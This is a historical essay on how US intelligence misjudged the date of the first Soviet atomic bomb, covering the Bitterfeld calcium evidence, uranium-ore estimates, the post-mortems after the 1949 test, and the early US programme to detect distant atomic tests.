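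Ordinary industry could not account for such an order. During the war Bitterfeld had made about five tons a month of 95 per cent pure calcium to remove traces of gas from radio tubes, and some 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. Neither use required distilled calcium. In the United States, non-atomic uses took only three to five tons a year, so the Soviets were ordering at least six times that amount every month. British intelligence surveyed civilian uses in Britain and on the Continent in case the calcium was a false lead. It also received copies of production reports from Bitterfeld engineers who had moved to the British zone.

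Frank Spedding, a specialist in uranium metal at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, explained why the calcium had to be so pure. Small amounts of elements such as boron absorb neutrons and can stop a chain reaction, and any boron in the calcium may end up in the uranium. The Soviet specification allowed less than one part per million of boron or cadmium. American intelligence obtained samples from Bitterfeld. By late 1947 Spedding had analysed them and found the distilled calcium adequate by American atomic standards.

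The shipping papers of July 1947 showed that the calcium was going to Elektrostal, where Krebs had met Riehl. According to Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* (1967), the British already knew that a ten-ton freight car of uranium ore was going there from Jachymov, Czechoslovakia, every ten days. A research laboratory would hardly need carloads of both materials, so the analysts concluded that Elektrostal had a factory making uranium metal in quantity.

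The best source came through Eric Welsh, who ran British atomic intelligence and had worked at Bitterfeld as a chemist in the 1930s. His agent in the plant supplied monthly box-by-box shipping figures, product analyses and changes in the Soviet specifications. Lowenhaupt judged that by 1948 the British and Americans knew as much about the technical side of the Bitterfeld operation as the Soviets did.

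These figures allowed the analysts to estimate how much uranium the Soviets were preparing to make. In uranium dioxide, each uranium atom is bound to two oxygen atoms, and a calcium atom can remove one of them. In uranium tetrafluoride there are four fluorine atoms, and a calcium atom can remove two. Either way it takes two calcium atoms to free one uranium atom:

UO₂ + 2Ca → U + 2CaO

UF₄ + 2Ca → U + 2CaF₂

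Two calcium atoms, weighing about 80 units together, free one uranium atom weighing 238, so each ton of calcium can yield at most 2.97 tons of uranium, and 30 tons can yield about 89. Because no factory process is perfectly efficient, the analysts assumed a yield of about 60 tons, two-thirds of the theoretical maximum. In his later account, Lowenhaupt also allowed for losses in distillation, with 25 tons of distilled calcium producing 50 to 60 tons of uranium a month.

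### Sixty tons a month

In the June 1947 report, analysts inferred from the calcium that the Soviets were building two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts, presumably modeled on the American ones at Hanford. According to Lowenhaupt, the analysts estimated that two such reactors would use about 500 tons of uranium a year, plus 200 tons for the first load, or about 700 tons in the first year. Fifty to 60 tons a month comes to 600 to 720 tons a year, so the calcium order was consistent with a plausible plan.

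The ore estimate did not fit that plan. The 514 tons of oxide in hand contained about 436 tons of uranium, which a factory making 60 tons of metal a month would use up in a little over seven months. If the Soviets could turn all 2,200 tons of reserves into metal without loss, they could run the factory for about three more years, until early 1951. The report concluded that the Soviets did not have enough ore for two such reactors, and added that their programme was not going well.

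The analysts discounted the calcium instead of concluding that their ore estimate was too low. The June 1947 report shows that the CIA's estimators considered the intelligence from Bitterfeld but gave the ore figures more weight, although Burr writes that they failed to consider it.

There were some good reasons to discount the calcium evidence. An order for calcium shows what a government hopes to make, and a government can build a large plant long before it has enough raw material to keep it running. The only ore shipments to Elektrostal that the analysts knew much about were also small, at ten tons every ten days, or about 30 tons a month. Even if the ore had been pure uranium oxide, it would have made only about 25 tons of metal a month.

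But the people ordering the calcium knew far more about Soviet ore than anyone in Washington. In April 1946 they had told Bitterfeld to expand production to 30 tons a month. By March 1947 they had ordered plans for more calcium plants inside the Soviet Union. The plans included a unit to supply the raw material, calcium chloride, with an option to double the unit's size later. They would probably not have kept expanding if they expected to run out of uranium within four years, so their orders were indirect evidence that they had more ore or expected to find it. Lowenhaupt writes that nobody in 1949 guessed that the option to double the chloride plant was the clue to follow for the long term.

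He blames the analysts' hubris in not considering that the Soviets might be planning with full engineering information and that the American ore estimate might be wrong. Steury suggests that analysts with scientific backgrounds may have been uncomfortable with "softer" information from secret sources. This seems less convincing, since the Bitterfeld evidence included laboratory measurements and shipping records. The ore estimate relied on old surveys of territory that Soviet geologists were still exploring.

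After the Soviet test, Willard Machle, the CIA's assistant director for scientific intelligence, blamed the estimates of the Soviet Union's domestic uranium supply, which analysts had based entirely on geological reasoning. In a memorandum to Hillenkoetter on 29 September 1949, he complained of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence" in estimating that supply.

By mid-1949 the calcium and ore evidence was closer together. The analysts estimated that the Soviets had accumulated 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal. The ore estimate implied a probable 850 tons of metal and a maximum of 1,320. The calcium figure was still more than three-quarters higher than the probable ore figure, but only 14 per cent above the maximum. The committee allowed for either one 250-megawatt Hanford-type graphite reactor or a heavy-water reactor, and treated any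 later reactors as part of its margin of error.

Lowenhaupt's section gave the calcium less weight than the ore in its estimates, but it still joined a British plan to sabotage the calcium. In the spring of 1948 Welsh suggested adding boric acid to it to ruin the uranium, but he feared that routine tests at Bitterfeld would expose his agent. Charles Campbell, one of Lowenhaupt's American colleagues, remembered that the Manhattan Project had made boron in which nearly 90 per cent of the atoms were boron-10, the isotope that absorbs neutrons. Ordinary boron has only about 20 per cent, so a smaller amount of the enriched boron would do the same damage.

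The Americans handed over the boron without paperwork, and the British got it as far as Bitterfeld. Then the plant there stopped distilling calcium for about a year. The agent would have had to add much more boron to the undistilled metal for enough to survive later purification, and he refused because he thought he would be caught. After the Soviet test the plan had no purpose, and the boron went back into storage at the Atomic Energy Commission.

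### What a shortage of ore can delay

Even a correct estimate of Soviet ore would not have justified forecasting the first bomb for mid-1953. Total uranium supply limits how many bombs a country can make, but a shortage delays the first one only if the country cannot gather enough uranium to start a production reactor and make plutonium for a single bomb.

By the analysts' own figures, the Soviets were well past that point. At 200 to 400 grams of plutonium per ton, ten kilograms of plutonium requires only 25 to 50 tons of uranium. A reactor needs more than that to run at all, so the real minimum is its first load. In 1945 Groves had considered 100 tons of uranium and thorium the smallest practical working stock for an atomic project. The analysts allowed 200 tons to load two Hanford-type reactors, and the first Soviet production reactor held roughly 150 tons. All these amounts are less than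 half the 436 tons of uranium that the Americans thought the Soviets already had in June 1947.

The first load could also supply the first bomb without more ore. At 200 grams per ton, 150 tons of uranium would produce 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for three bombs containing ten kilograms each. A country with only 436 tons of uranium could have made at least eight bombs.

The June 1947 report was right to consider how much metal the Soviets had made, because a shortage of mills or refining equipment could delay a first bomb. But calcium was better evidence than geology about the step from ore to metal. A factory making 60 tons of metal a month would need two and a half months to produce a 150-ton reactor load, and ten months at a quarter of that rate.

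The CIA's July 1948 revision also shows that the date depended little on ore. The agency raised its estimates of Soviet reserves and of the stockpile but still thought 1953 the likely year for a first bomb. If a shortage of ore had been the reason for that date, the larger reserves should have brought it forward. A year later, Arneson explained that the supply of heavy water limited the earliest date, and he used the ore figures only for the stockpile.

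Export controls were the analysts' other reason to expect a delay. Steury dates these to April 1946 and attributes them to the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which Western governments restricted trade with the Soviet bloc. Lewis (1990) records in *COCOM* that the committee began in 1949, so the 1946 date is too early. Steury may have taken it from Lowenhaupt, who recalls that the United States put vacuum pumps on the "COCOM" list in April 1946 and so blocked a Soviet order in New York, but that must have been an American list.

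In mid-1947 the American command in Germany also stopped shipments of vacuum pumps and heat-resistant steel to the Soviet zone, after learning that the Bitterfeld plant was short of both. Lowenhaupt was unsure whether the controls slowed the Soviet programme at all. Bitterfeld still made calcium of atomic quality that year.

The purity of the Bitterfeld calcium might also have helped analysts estimate the date of the first Soviet bomb. A graphite reactor needs purer uranium than a heavy-water reactor, and the Soviet specifications were strict enough for graphite. This mattered because in July 1949 the committee thought that relying on heavy water alone would delay the first bomb until at least mid-1951. Lowenhaupt finds it odd that nobody inferred a graphite reactor from the specifications. He supposes that the analysts were thinking of American practice, because the United States used the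 same very pure uranium in its heavy-water research reactor.

In November 1946 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld specifications with limits calculated only from how strongly each impurity should absorb neutrons. In February 1947 they replaced these with more realistic limits, which suggested that they had measured the impurities' effects. The analysts thought the measurements came from a partial model of a reactor, too small to sustain a chain reaction. They assumed that the first working reactor did not start until mid- to late 1947, an assumption that Lowenhaupt calls crucial to their earliest date. In fact the reactor had started in Moscow on Christmas Day 1946. Adding to that date the time the Americans took to get from their first reactor to their first test gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the Soviet explosion.

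## What the Soviet programme did, and why the estimates were late

The programme that built the Moscow reactor of Christmas Day 1946 had begun with good physicists but almost no uranium. Zhores Medvedev writes in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* that Kurchatov asked for 200 tonnes of pure uranium metal to begin work on the bomb, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for a production reactor. Kurchatov had 700 grams of uranium powder, left over from before the war.

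Stalin made the bomb a top priority only after the United States had used one. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, his government created a special committee under Beria to run the project. According to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study based on Russian publications, central planning allowed Soviet leaders to concentrate people, materials and money on it. The country already had the scientists. Georgy Flerov had discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. Yuly Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, had taken his doctorate at Cambridge under Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus.

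The first large supply of uranium came from Germany, where Soviet forces seized about 300 tons at the end of the war. Pavel Oleynikov, who studied the German scientists' part in the project, stresses the great value of this uranium (cited in Burr 2018, *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*). Even if all of it was oxide, which is about 85 per cent uranium by weight, it contained some 250 tons of metal. By Kurchatov's figures, he needed 200 tons for both reactors. Refining would have used up some of the difference, but the captured stock could have come close to supplying the first bomb by itself.

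For later bombs, the Soviet Union mined uranium from the deposits in Saxony and Czechoslovakia that American analysts knew about, and expanded its own mining in Central Asia. By 1946, Steury writes, it was also mining deposits in the Urals. These deposits were poorer than the best foreign ores but good enough.

The Moscow reactor, F-1, proved that the graphite and uranium were pure enough, but it made very little plutonium because its power was so low. For the same reason, it was still running on its original fuel in 2009, according to *Rare Photos of the Soviet Bomb Project* (2012), a post on the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data. The plutonium for the first bomb came from Reactor A, the graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk, which was running by June 1948.

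During Reactor A's first year, the aluminium tubes that held its fuel corroded and leaked, and in January 1949 the operators shut it down for about two months to replace them. In his review *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (2004), the historian David Holloway writes that Arkadii Kruglov's history of the industry describes the reactor's start-up problems in some detail and shows how the hurry led managers to neglect their workers' health. By the summer the programme had enough plutonium for one bomb, which it tested on 29 August.

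| Stage | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First reactor starts | 2 December 1942 | 25 December 1946 |
| First large production reactor starts | September 1944 | June 1948 |
| First test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 |
| First reactor to production reactor | About 22 months | About 18 months |
| Production reactor to test | About 10 months | About 14 months |

The Soviet Union built its production reactor faster than the United States had, then lost that lead while it struggled with a single reactor, whereas the Americans had three running at Hanford by early 1945. Steury writes that American experience was not a valid guide to the Soviet timeline, but the two programmes took the same time, to within three weeks, to get from first reactor to first test.

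### How late the forecasts were

In July 1949 the joint committee thought the Soviets needed at least another year, and probably four, to test a bomb. They tested one two months later, ten months before the committee's earliest possible date and three years and ten months before its most probable one.

The earliest possible date was wrong because the analysts dated the first Soviet reactor at least six months too late. The most probable date was further off because it also included three years for expected delays. Explaining this larger error requires showing why the delays did not happen or what made up for them.

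The error in the earliest possible date was smaller than the error in the most probable date, but in one way more serious. A most probable date can be years off even if the analysts reasoned well, because less likely things happen. An earliest possible date is supposed to hold even if everything goes well for the other side, so a test before that date means the analysts misjudged what the other side had already done.

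### The post-mortems

Willard Machle, who blamed the geological estimates of Soviet uranium in his memorandum of 29 September, had a stake in the explanation. On 24 August, five days before the test, his own Office of Scientific Intelligence had issued a report that forecast a Soviet bomb for mid-1953.

Steury takes Machle to mean that the CIA had failed more at analysis, combining and interpreting what it knew, than at collecting information. The calcium evidence supports that reading, because the analysts had it and discounted it. But collection had also failed, since no source had told the analysts when the first Soviet reactor started or that the production reactor used graphite. They could not have worked out either fact from the ore figures.

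At the congressional hearing of 17 October, Hillenkoetter denied that the test had surprised the CIA. Senator Millikin complained that the country had not had an adequate intelligence organisation and that Hillenkoetter gave him no assurance it would get one. Representative Chester Holifield defended the director, saying that nobody could order intelligence out of Russia "like you order groceries in the morning".

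Hillenkoetter's defence had merit. The CIA had given Truman the mid-1950 date in writing nearly fourteen months before the test, so a cautious planner had a date to prepare for that was off by less than a year. The analysts were also studying a country that had stopped publishing nuclear research and allowed almost no foreigners near its plants. Hillenkoetter also told the committee, which was reluctant to hear it, that Americans who assumed the Russians "are dumb or something" were deluding themselves.

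His denial of surprise is harder to accept, because he defended the agency by citing mid-1950, the date it had advised people not to expect. Eight days later, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) also compared the test with the mid-1950 date and left out mid-1953.

Houghton counts six explanations for the early Soviet bomb in the 137-page transcript of the hearing: published American information, a start before 1945, espionage, unexpected sources of uranium, disregard for safety, and captured Germans. None of them, he notes, gave Soviet scientists any credit. This is slightly unfair to Hillenkoetter. Burr records that when Senator Edwin Johnson doubted that the Soviets had found the best method by luck and without help, Hillenkoetter cited the quality of Soviet science.

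### Help from spies, Germans and the American example

Johnson was right to suspect that the Soviets had help. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who had worked at Los Alamos on implosion, which the plutonium bomb depends on, had passed what he knew to the Soviet Union. The Nuclear Museum describes his information as important for the bomb's design and technical specifications. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* calls the first Soviet reactor and bomb almost exact copies of American ones.

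Burr, citing Holloway, estimates that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Without it, the test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951. Espionage is enough to explain why the test came before the earliest possible date in the US estimates, but it leaves two to three years of the error in the mid-1953 forecast unexplained. The British had predicted January 1951, which was a fair forecast for a programme without spies because it falls within that range.

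CIA analysts did not make this allowance. According to Steury, ORE believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project, and the CIA still held that view in July 1950, five months after British police arrested Fuchs. The analysts had reasoned that the shortage of good ore cancelled any advantage from stolen secrets or German scientists. This reasoning had some logic, since a bomb design is useless without plutonium, but their mistaken belief about uranium led them to dismiss the evidence about both espionage and German scientists.

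The German specialists contributed, though less directly than newspapers claimed in 1949. In 1957 the CIA reviewed their work and called its total effect "considerable". It credited them with speeding up the production of uranium metal and with advances in separating isotopes, making heavy water and designing reactors. The first Soviet bomb needed neither separated isotopes nor heavy water. Nikolaus Riehl's team at Elektrostal mattered most for that bomb, because Reactor A could not start without uranium metal.

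The 1957 review probably overstates the German contribution. It relied entirely on interviews with the returned specialists, who had reason to rate their own work highly. The Soviets had also kept them out of weapons design, so they could not easily compare their work with the rest of the project. Houghton adds that Germany had not been close to building a bomb, and that the Western Allies had captured its best nuclear scientists. Uranium from Germany may have helped the Soviet Union more than the German specialists did.

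Every country after 1945 also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. In September 1945, 300 scientists at Los Alamos signed a memorandum warning against using the American project to judge how long others would take. The United States had needed six and a half years from the discovery of fission, but a second country could skip much of the laboratory work, and the scientists thought it "highly probable" that another country would succeed within a few years.

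Stalin's behaviour supports their argument. He gave the project modest resources until a bomb had been shown to work, then gave its leaders whatever they asked for. But knowing that a bomb works saves time mostly at the start, when a government is deciding whether to spend the money and which methods to try. ORE began counting from a first reactor, by which point the Americans had also made most of those choices. The knowledge does not seem to have made the Soviets any faster after that.

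Newspapers in 1949 made more of the Smyth Report, the physicist Henry Smyth's official account of the Manhattan Project, which the US government published on 12 August 1945. It left out the details of manufacture. Before its release James Conant, a scientific administrator who had helped run the project, argued that anyone could gather the same information in under three months with very little money. He was pressing for publication, so he had a motive to play down the report's value, but even if the work would have taken four times as long, the report saved the Soviets less than a year of gathering information.

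Another explanation came from a former Air Force major, who testified in December 1949 that American officials had helped to send uranium to the Soviet Union during the war. The shipments Houghton lists from those hearings total about 1,400 pounds, mostly in compounds, which is less than a third of one per cent of the 200 tonnes Kurchatov needed.

The claim that the Soviets neglected safety is better supported. In the October 1949 issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the strategist Bernard Brodie suggested that the Soviets had done without the safeguards used in America, and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch suspected that they had used slave labour for dangerous tasks. Houghton treats such claims as another way of denying the Soviets credit, and for some readers they surely were. Yet Kruglov's history documents the harm to workers, and Germans who had handled highly radioactive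 waste at Sungul, an institute in the Urals, told the CIA that they had seen very little remote-handling equipment there. These shortcuts must have saved some time, although there is no good estimate of how much.

A *New York Times* article published the day after Truman's announcement blamed the forecasters for assuming that Soviet work began only after Hiroshima. It proposed counting from January 1939, which would make the Soviet effort ten years long and much less impressive. The programme actually began in 1943 and was tiny for its first two years, so the early start helped mainly because Kurchatov had a team and a plan ready in August 1945.

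These time savings cannot simply be added together, because the stolen design and the captured uranium shortened different jobs that went on at the same time. Still, without spies, German metalworkers and German uranium, the Soviet Union might not have tested a bomb until 1952 or 1953. This is the best defence of the official date, but it does not excuse the forecast, because the analysts knew the Germans were there and had decided that they made no difference.

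### Attention, coordination and the low opinion of Soviet science

Steury suggests that ORE paid too little attention to the Soviet atomic bomb. None of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the subject. Its analysts were busy with the Berlin blockade, the possibility of a communist election victory in Italy and whether the Soviet Union meant to attack the West, and they correctly concluded that it did not.

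The count overstates the neglect. The CIA's atomic specialists reported separately on the Soviet programme throughout these years, roughly every six months by the end, and their reports contained the dates that went to the president and Congress. But the subject lacked readers inside ORE who might have challenged the specialists' conclusions. Anyone writing a full estimate would have had to explain why mid-1953 was more likely than 1951, which none of the surviving reports does convincingly.

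Houghton puts more weight on organisation. During the war Groves had controlled all American intelligence on the German bomb project. Late in 1944 his team established from documents captured in Strasbourg that Germany was years from having a bomb. After the war the government scattered his people across several agencies. Early in 1949 a committee reviewing the CIA criticised it for a "lack of coordination" in scientific intelligence.

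Agencies kept information from each other. The CIA's *Venona Part I Documents Illustrating US Response to Soviet Espionage*, a collection on the American effort to decode Soviet intelligence cables, includes an FBI agent's memorandum about Fuchs dated 26 September 1949, so the FBI was looking into him three weeks before Senator Johnson asked his question. In February 1950 an official complained that the interagency committee on atomic intelligence was not receiving useful information from counter-espionage.

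But the FBI's work on Fuchs came too late to correct the July estimate, and better coordination would not obviously have produced a better date. The same analysts already had both the calcium reports and the ore estimates, and the other agencies saw the CIA's forecast and agreed with it. Houghton's comparison with Germany also overlooks an important difference in access. Groves's men got their decisive evidence by following an invading army into Strasbourg, and American intelligence had no such way into Chelyabinsk.

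Houghton's other main argument is that Americans underestimated Soviet science. Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that his estimate of 15 to 20 years might be wrong "in the other direction", and that the Soviets might need 40 or 50. Acquaintances who had been to the Soviet Union had persuaded him that its system would never produce men with the courage to make the necessary mistakes. The weapons physicist Herbert York remembered a joke from the period that Soviet agents could not yet bring atomic bombs into American cities in suitcases because the Soviets had still to develop the suitcase.

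Snobbery was only part of the reason for this opinion. The Soviet government had put Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, in charge of much of the country's biology, and his chief opponent had died in prison. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had already reported ideological attacks on Soviet physicists when it devoted its May 1949 issue to the Lysenko affair. Readers could reasonably fear for Soviet physics as a whole, but they had less reason to think that Stalin would let ideology interfere with a weapon he badly wanted.

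This low opinion is hard to trace in the official estimates. ORE's analysts were physicists and engineers, and the reasons they wrote down concerned ore and equipment. Houghton's best quotations come from generals, politicians and later memoirs. But a shortage of ore could not have delayed a first bomb by three years, and the analysts never showed that export controls could have done so. It is easier to understand why they believed in a long delay on such weak evidence if nearly everyone around them already expected the Soviets to be slow.

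Vannevar Bush is an example of how the expectation grew. In 1944 he and Conant thought the Soviets could build a bomb in three or four years. In *Modern Arms and Free Men* (1949), he wrote that informed opinion now expected the Soviets to need longer than it had just after the war. He was referring to the time needed to build a stockpile comparable to the American one, a later stage than a first test. He granted that a dictatorship could order effort "no matter how much it hurts", but thought the Soviets lacked skilled men, suitable plants and "the resourcefulness of free men".

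## Building a system to detect distant atomic tests

While the forecasters were settling on 1953, other officials were preparing to detect a Soviet test whenever it came. They began in September 1946, a month before ORE's first estimate. It made sense to start before they had a firm date, because to recognise bomb debris in the air they had to know how much radioactivity the air normally carried, which would take months of routine sampling to learn. They also needed real explosions to try their instruments on, and the only ones available were American tests, which came nearly two years apart.

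An accident had already shown that debris from an atomic explosion could travel a long way. Eastman Kodak found fogged spots on X-ray film that had been packed for about two weeks in strawboard, a coarse cardboard. A mill at Vincennes, Indiana, had made the board on 6 August 1945, three weeks after the first American test and more than 1,000 miles from it. The board gave off beta radiation but no alpha radiation, which ruled out natural radioactive materials. The radiation had a half-life of about 30 days, which fitted cerium-141, a fission product. The wind had probably carried the cerium from New Mexico, and the mill had taken it in with river water. But Kodak found the debris by luck, in a product unusually sensitive to radiation. A detection system would have to find debris from a bomb that had exploded at an unknown time and place.

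### From an inquiry to an order

General Hoyt Vandenberg, head of the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor, made the first official inquiry in September 1946, when he wrote to Groves proposing that his group coordinate the detection of foreign atomic tests. Northrup and Rock write that he asked about suitable instruments and requested data from Operation Crossroads, the two American tests at Bikini Atoll that summer. Some acoustic devices and air sampling by modified B-29 bombers had looked promising there. Groves replied at the end of December that detection was feasible, but that the instruments and procedures needed more work. He thought a military agency should be in charge.

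In March 1947 Vandenberg asked the armed services, the Atomic Energy Commission and the government's research board to join him in setting up a committee of specialists. In April Lewis Strauss, a Wall Street banker who had become one of the five atomic energy commissioners, wrote that continuous monitoring of the upper atmosphere "would perhaps be the only means" of discovering another country's test. *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, an article in the history magazine *Invention & Technology*, gives Strauss most of the credit. Strauss deserves credit for the pressure he applied over the next few months, but Vandenberg had raised the question before Strauss joined the Commission.

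The committee's conclusions appear in the Central Intelligence Group's *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1947), a memorandum that Hillenkoetter, Vandenberg's successor, sent to the Secretary of War on 30 June. The committee wanted to determine the time and place of every large explosion on earth and establish "beyond all doubt" whether it was atomic. It proposed to locate explosions by sound and ground waves, then send ships or aircraft to collect samples as near the scene as practical. Chemical and radiological analysis would show whether the explosion was atomic.

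The committee estimated that the complete network would take about two years. It wanted air sampling to start immediately, because future bomb tests might change the natural background before anyone had measured it. It also noted that these early flights might catch debris from a real explosion.

Two years from 30 June 1947 was the end of June 1949, two months before the Soviet test and six months before ORE's earliest date at the time for a Soviet bomb. But David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied in July 1947 that the Commission could not regard two years as "acceptable or realistic".

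Strauss took the matter to James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, who had employed him as an aide during the war. According to Strauss, Forrestal could not believe that nobody was watching for Soviet tests: "Hell! We must be doing it!" He made a few telephone calls and became convinced that nobody was. Strauss told him that if neither service did the monitoring, the Commission would have to ask Congress for money to buy planes and hire pilots, and Congress would then learn that nobody had been doing it. Burr writes that Strauss wanted to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". That argument depended on the consequences of missing a Soviet test, and it would have applied whether the most likely date was 1950 or 1953.

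On 16 September 1947, Eisenhower assigned the job of detecting distant atomic tests to the Army Air Forces, which became the independent US Air Force two days later. He directed them to use existing people and facilities as far as possible. His directive provided no money and set no priority for the work, which caused trouble for the next two years.

Friedman and colleagues date the founding of AFOAT-1, the office that ran the programme, to December 1947, while Burr's *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System* gives August 1948. The US Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol 1* (1948) explains the earlier date. On 14 December 1947 Major General Albert Hegenberger joined the Air Force's Special Weapons Group to organise the programme, and by early January he had a small staff that included Northrup. The office, then called AFMSW-1, became AFOAT-1 in a reorganisation in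 August 1948, when it was moving from trials to regular surveillance.

### The candidate methods

The Air Force had several ways to look for an explosion, but each had an obvious drawback.

Seismographs, which record waves travelling through the ground, were already in use at many sites around the world, and the US Coast and Geodetic Survey could check their records for signs of a test. But a bomb that explodes high in the air passes little of its energy to the ground, and an underground explosion can look like an earthquake.

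Acoustic instruments register pressure waves in the air that are too low in frequency for people to hear. The Army Signal Corps planned a network of ground stations to detect these waves, and the Air Force hung listening equipment from balloons. In *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System*, Burr notes that secret flights in New Mexico for one balloon project, Mogul, later contributed to stories about UFOs. An acoustic record could reveal a large explosion and help locate it, but could not prove it was atomic.

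Debris could provide that proof. Aircraft could trap the particles by drawing air through filter paper, or ground stations could collect particles that rain had washed out of the air. Counters could also measure the radiation from a passing cloud, but they left no sample for a laboratory to analyse. All these methods depended on enough debris travelling thousands of miles in a collectable form.

### Oppenheimer's doubt and Henriques's answer

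J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, doubted that debris from a bomb exploded high in the air could be detected far away. Near the ground, a fireball draws up soil, and the vaporised remains of the bomb can settle on the grains as they cool. A high explosion draws up no soil, so Oppenheimer expected its debris particles to be too few and too small to detect at a distance.

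In June 1947 the interagency committee said that suitable techniques and instruments were "actually or potentially" available. That December, an advisory panel chaired by Oppenheimer expressed "grave doubts" that they were available "either potentially or actually". The two groups had much the same evidence, mostly from Crossroads. The committee meant that instruments could measure debris if aircraft collected it, whereas Oppenheimer questioned whether there would be any debris to collect.

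Frederick Henriques, the chief scientist of Tracerlab, joined the argument almost by chance. The firm had begun in Boston in March 1946 as a maker of radiation instruments. In January 1948, one of its engineers was repairing equipment at the Signal Corps laboratory in Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, when he learned that the Army was about to buy many such instruments for a secret purpose. Henriques and the sales manager hurried to Fort Monmouth. They had security clearances but no official need to know, and they worked out the purpose by talking to the scientists there. The Army had nobody to run the instruments, so Henriques offered to find the staff.

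Participants at an Air Force meeting in early March agreed that only seismic detection had promise, and only for tests on the ground. *Invention & Technology* quotes Oppenheimer as saying, "This program is nonsense." He thought there was very little chance of collecting fission fragments from a thousand miles away.

Henriques spent most of that night calculating in his hotel room. He concluded that the material "has got to condense of itself and form particles", even without soil, because the vaporised remains of the bomb would clump together as they cooled. A filter would miss individual atoms but could trap large enough particles, and his figures suggested that the vapour would form these before it spread too thinly through the air.

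The next day Henriques showed his calculations to the physicist Edward Teller and to Roderick Spence, who led radiochemistry at Los Alamos. Both thought they looked promising. Part or all of this story comes from what Henriques told Charles Ziegler, an anthropologist and physicist, in 1981. Henriques had been trying to win business for his company when he showed them the calculations. His argument could soon be tested, because the United States was about to explode three bombs in the Pacific.

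### The Sandstone trials

Operation Sandstone, held at Eniwetok Atoll in April and May 1948, was mainly a test of new bomb designs, but some officials thought detection nearly as important. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Status of Test Program* (1947) records that in November 1947 Vannevar Bush thought the government should postpone the tests if the Air Force could not be ready to use them for detection. In December Forrestal, by then Secretary of Defense, called it "essential" to try out detection methods at the next Pacific tests.

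The detection trials, code-named Fitzwilliam, were hurried. The staff had six weeks to prepare, and much of the radiation equipment arrived too late for proper calibration or for its operators to get used to it. Tracerlab taught a two-week course at an air base in California for people from the Air Force, Army and Navy. The Air Force thought two weeks too short, but the graduates had all the equipment running by the first explosion, on 15 April. The Commission lent money left over from the Manhattan Project, with Strauss's help, and other agencies advanced the rest.

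The teams tried nearly every detection method they could think of. They put seismographs on the atoll, acoustic stations around the northern hemisphere, and radiation counters on land, ships, aircraft and balloons. They also looked for disturbances in the earth's magnetic field and in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere. A headquarters at Eniwetok passed on the expected times of the explosions and used meteorologists' predictions of the radioactive cloud's path to direct aircraft towards it.

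The table compares the main methods. The ranges come from the Air Force's report, except the one for the aircraft filters, which comes from *Invention & Technology*.

| Method | Result at Sandstone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seismographs | Signals only within several hundred miles | Missed distant air bursts; could not separate an underground test from an earthquake |
| Acoustic instruments | Signals at up to 1,000 to 1,700 miles | Could not show that an explosion was atomic |
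| Radiation counters on the ground | Readings at up to about 600 miles | Too little debris reached ground level farther away |
| Filters on aircraft | Debris from all three bombs, thousands of miles away | An aircraft had to fly through the debris |
| Rainwater | Fairly large samples of debris | Rain had to fall on a collecting station as the cloud passed over |

Semipalatinsk is roughly 3,000 miles from both western Germany and northern Japan. Given the detection ranges measured at Sandstone, acoustic instruments and ground counters in either place would probably not have detected a test at Semipalatinsk.

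Filters were more sensitive than direct measurement because they gathered particles from a large volume of air onto one piece of paper. The US Air Force estimated that such methods could detect debris about a thousand times more dilute. B-29s carried the filters in boxes mounted outside the aircraft, using a paper developed for protection against chemical weapons. After a flight, technicians usually waited four hours for most of the natural radioactivity to decay before measuring the paper.

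Meteorologists could locate an explosion by tracking its cloud with filter flights, estimating when the debris had formed, and tracing the winds back to the source. They located all three Sandstone tests this way, with what the Air Force called "surprising accuracy". The results were encouraging, but Sandstone was not a fair trial of locating a secret test, because the Air Force had known where the bombs would explode and had told its field stations when to expect them.

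The trials also left part of Oppenheimer's objection unanswered. Microscopes showed tiny, perfect metal spheres in the debris, which supported Henriques's idea that the bomb's own vapour would condense. But the bombs had exploded near the ground and vaporised a lot of soil, so the trials did not show how much debris a filter could collect after an explosion high in the air. They more closely resembled the first Soviet test, because the Soviet Union exploded that bomb on a tower.

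Sandstone still gave the Air Force good reason to rely on aircraft filters. They were the only method that worked at very long range without depending on local rain, and they supplied samples that a laboratory could analyse. Oppenheimer seems to have accepted the result. In August 1948 a committee he chaired supported debris sampling and rejected the Air Force's request for more acoustic research.

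### The interim network

The Air Force could begin surveillance quickly because its weather service already flew long routes over the North Pacific and the Arctic. Weather observations during Sandstone had shown where aircraft over the Pacific could intercept air moving east from the Soviet Union. On 29 October 1948 the Research and Development Board, which controlled the Defense Department's research spending, approved routine monitoring flights. Burr dates regular operation of the Air Force's Interim Surveillance Research Net to the spring of 1949.

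Three weather squadrons flew filter-equipped B-29s on routes that included Japan, Alaska and the North Pole. From April 1949 one of them, the 375th, flew two missions a day from Eielson Air Force Base near Fairbanks, Alaska. One aircraft flew to the Pole and back, and another flew to Japan and returned the next day. Every three hours each crew depressurised the aircraft and put a fresh 9-by-22-inch filter paper in the sampler. Northrup and Rock write that the crews knew about this routine but not its purpose.

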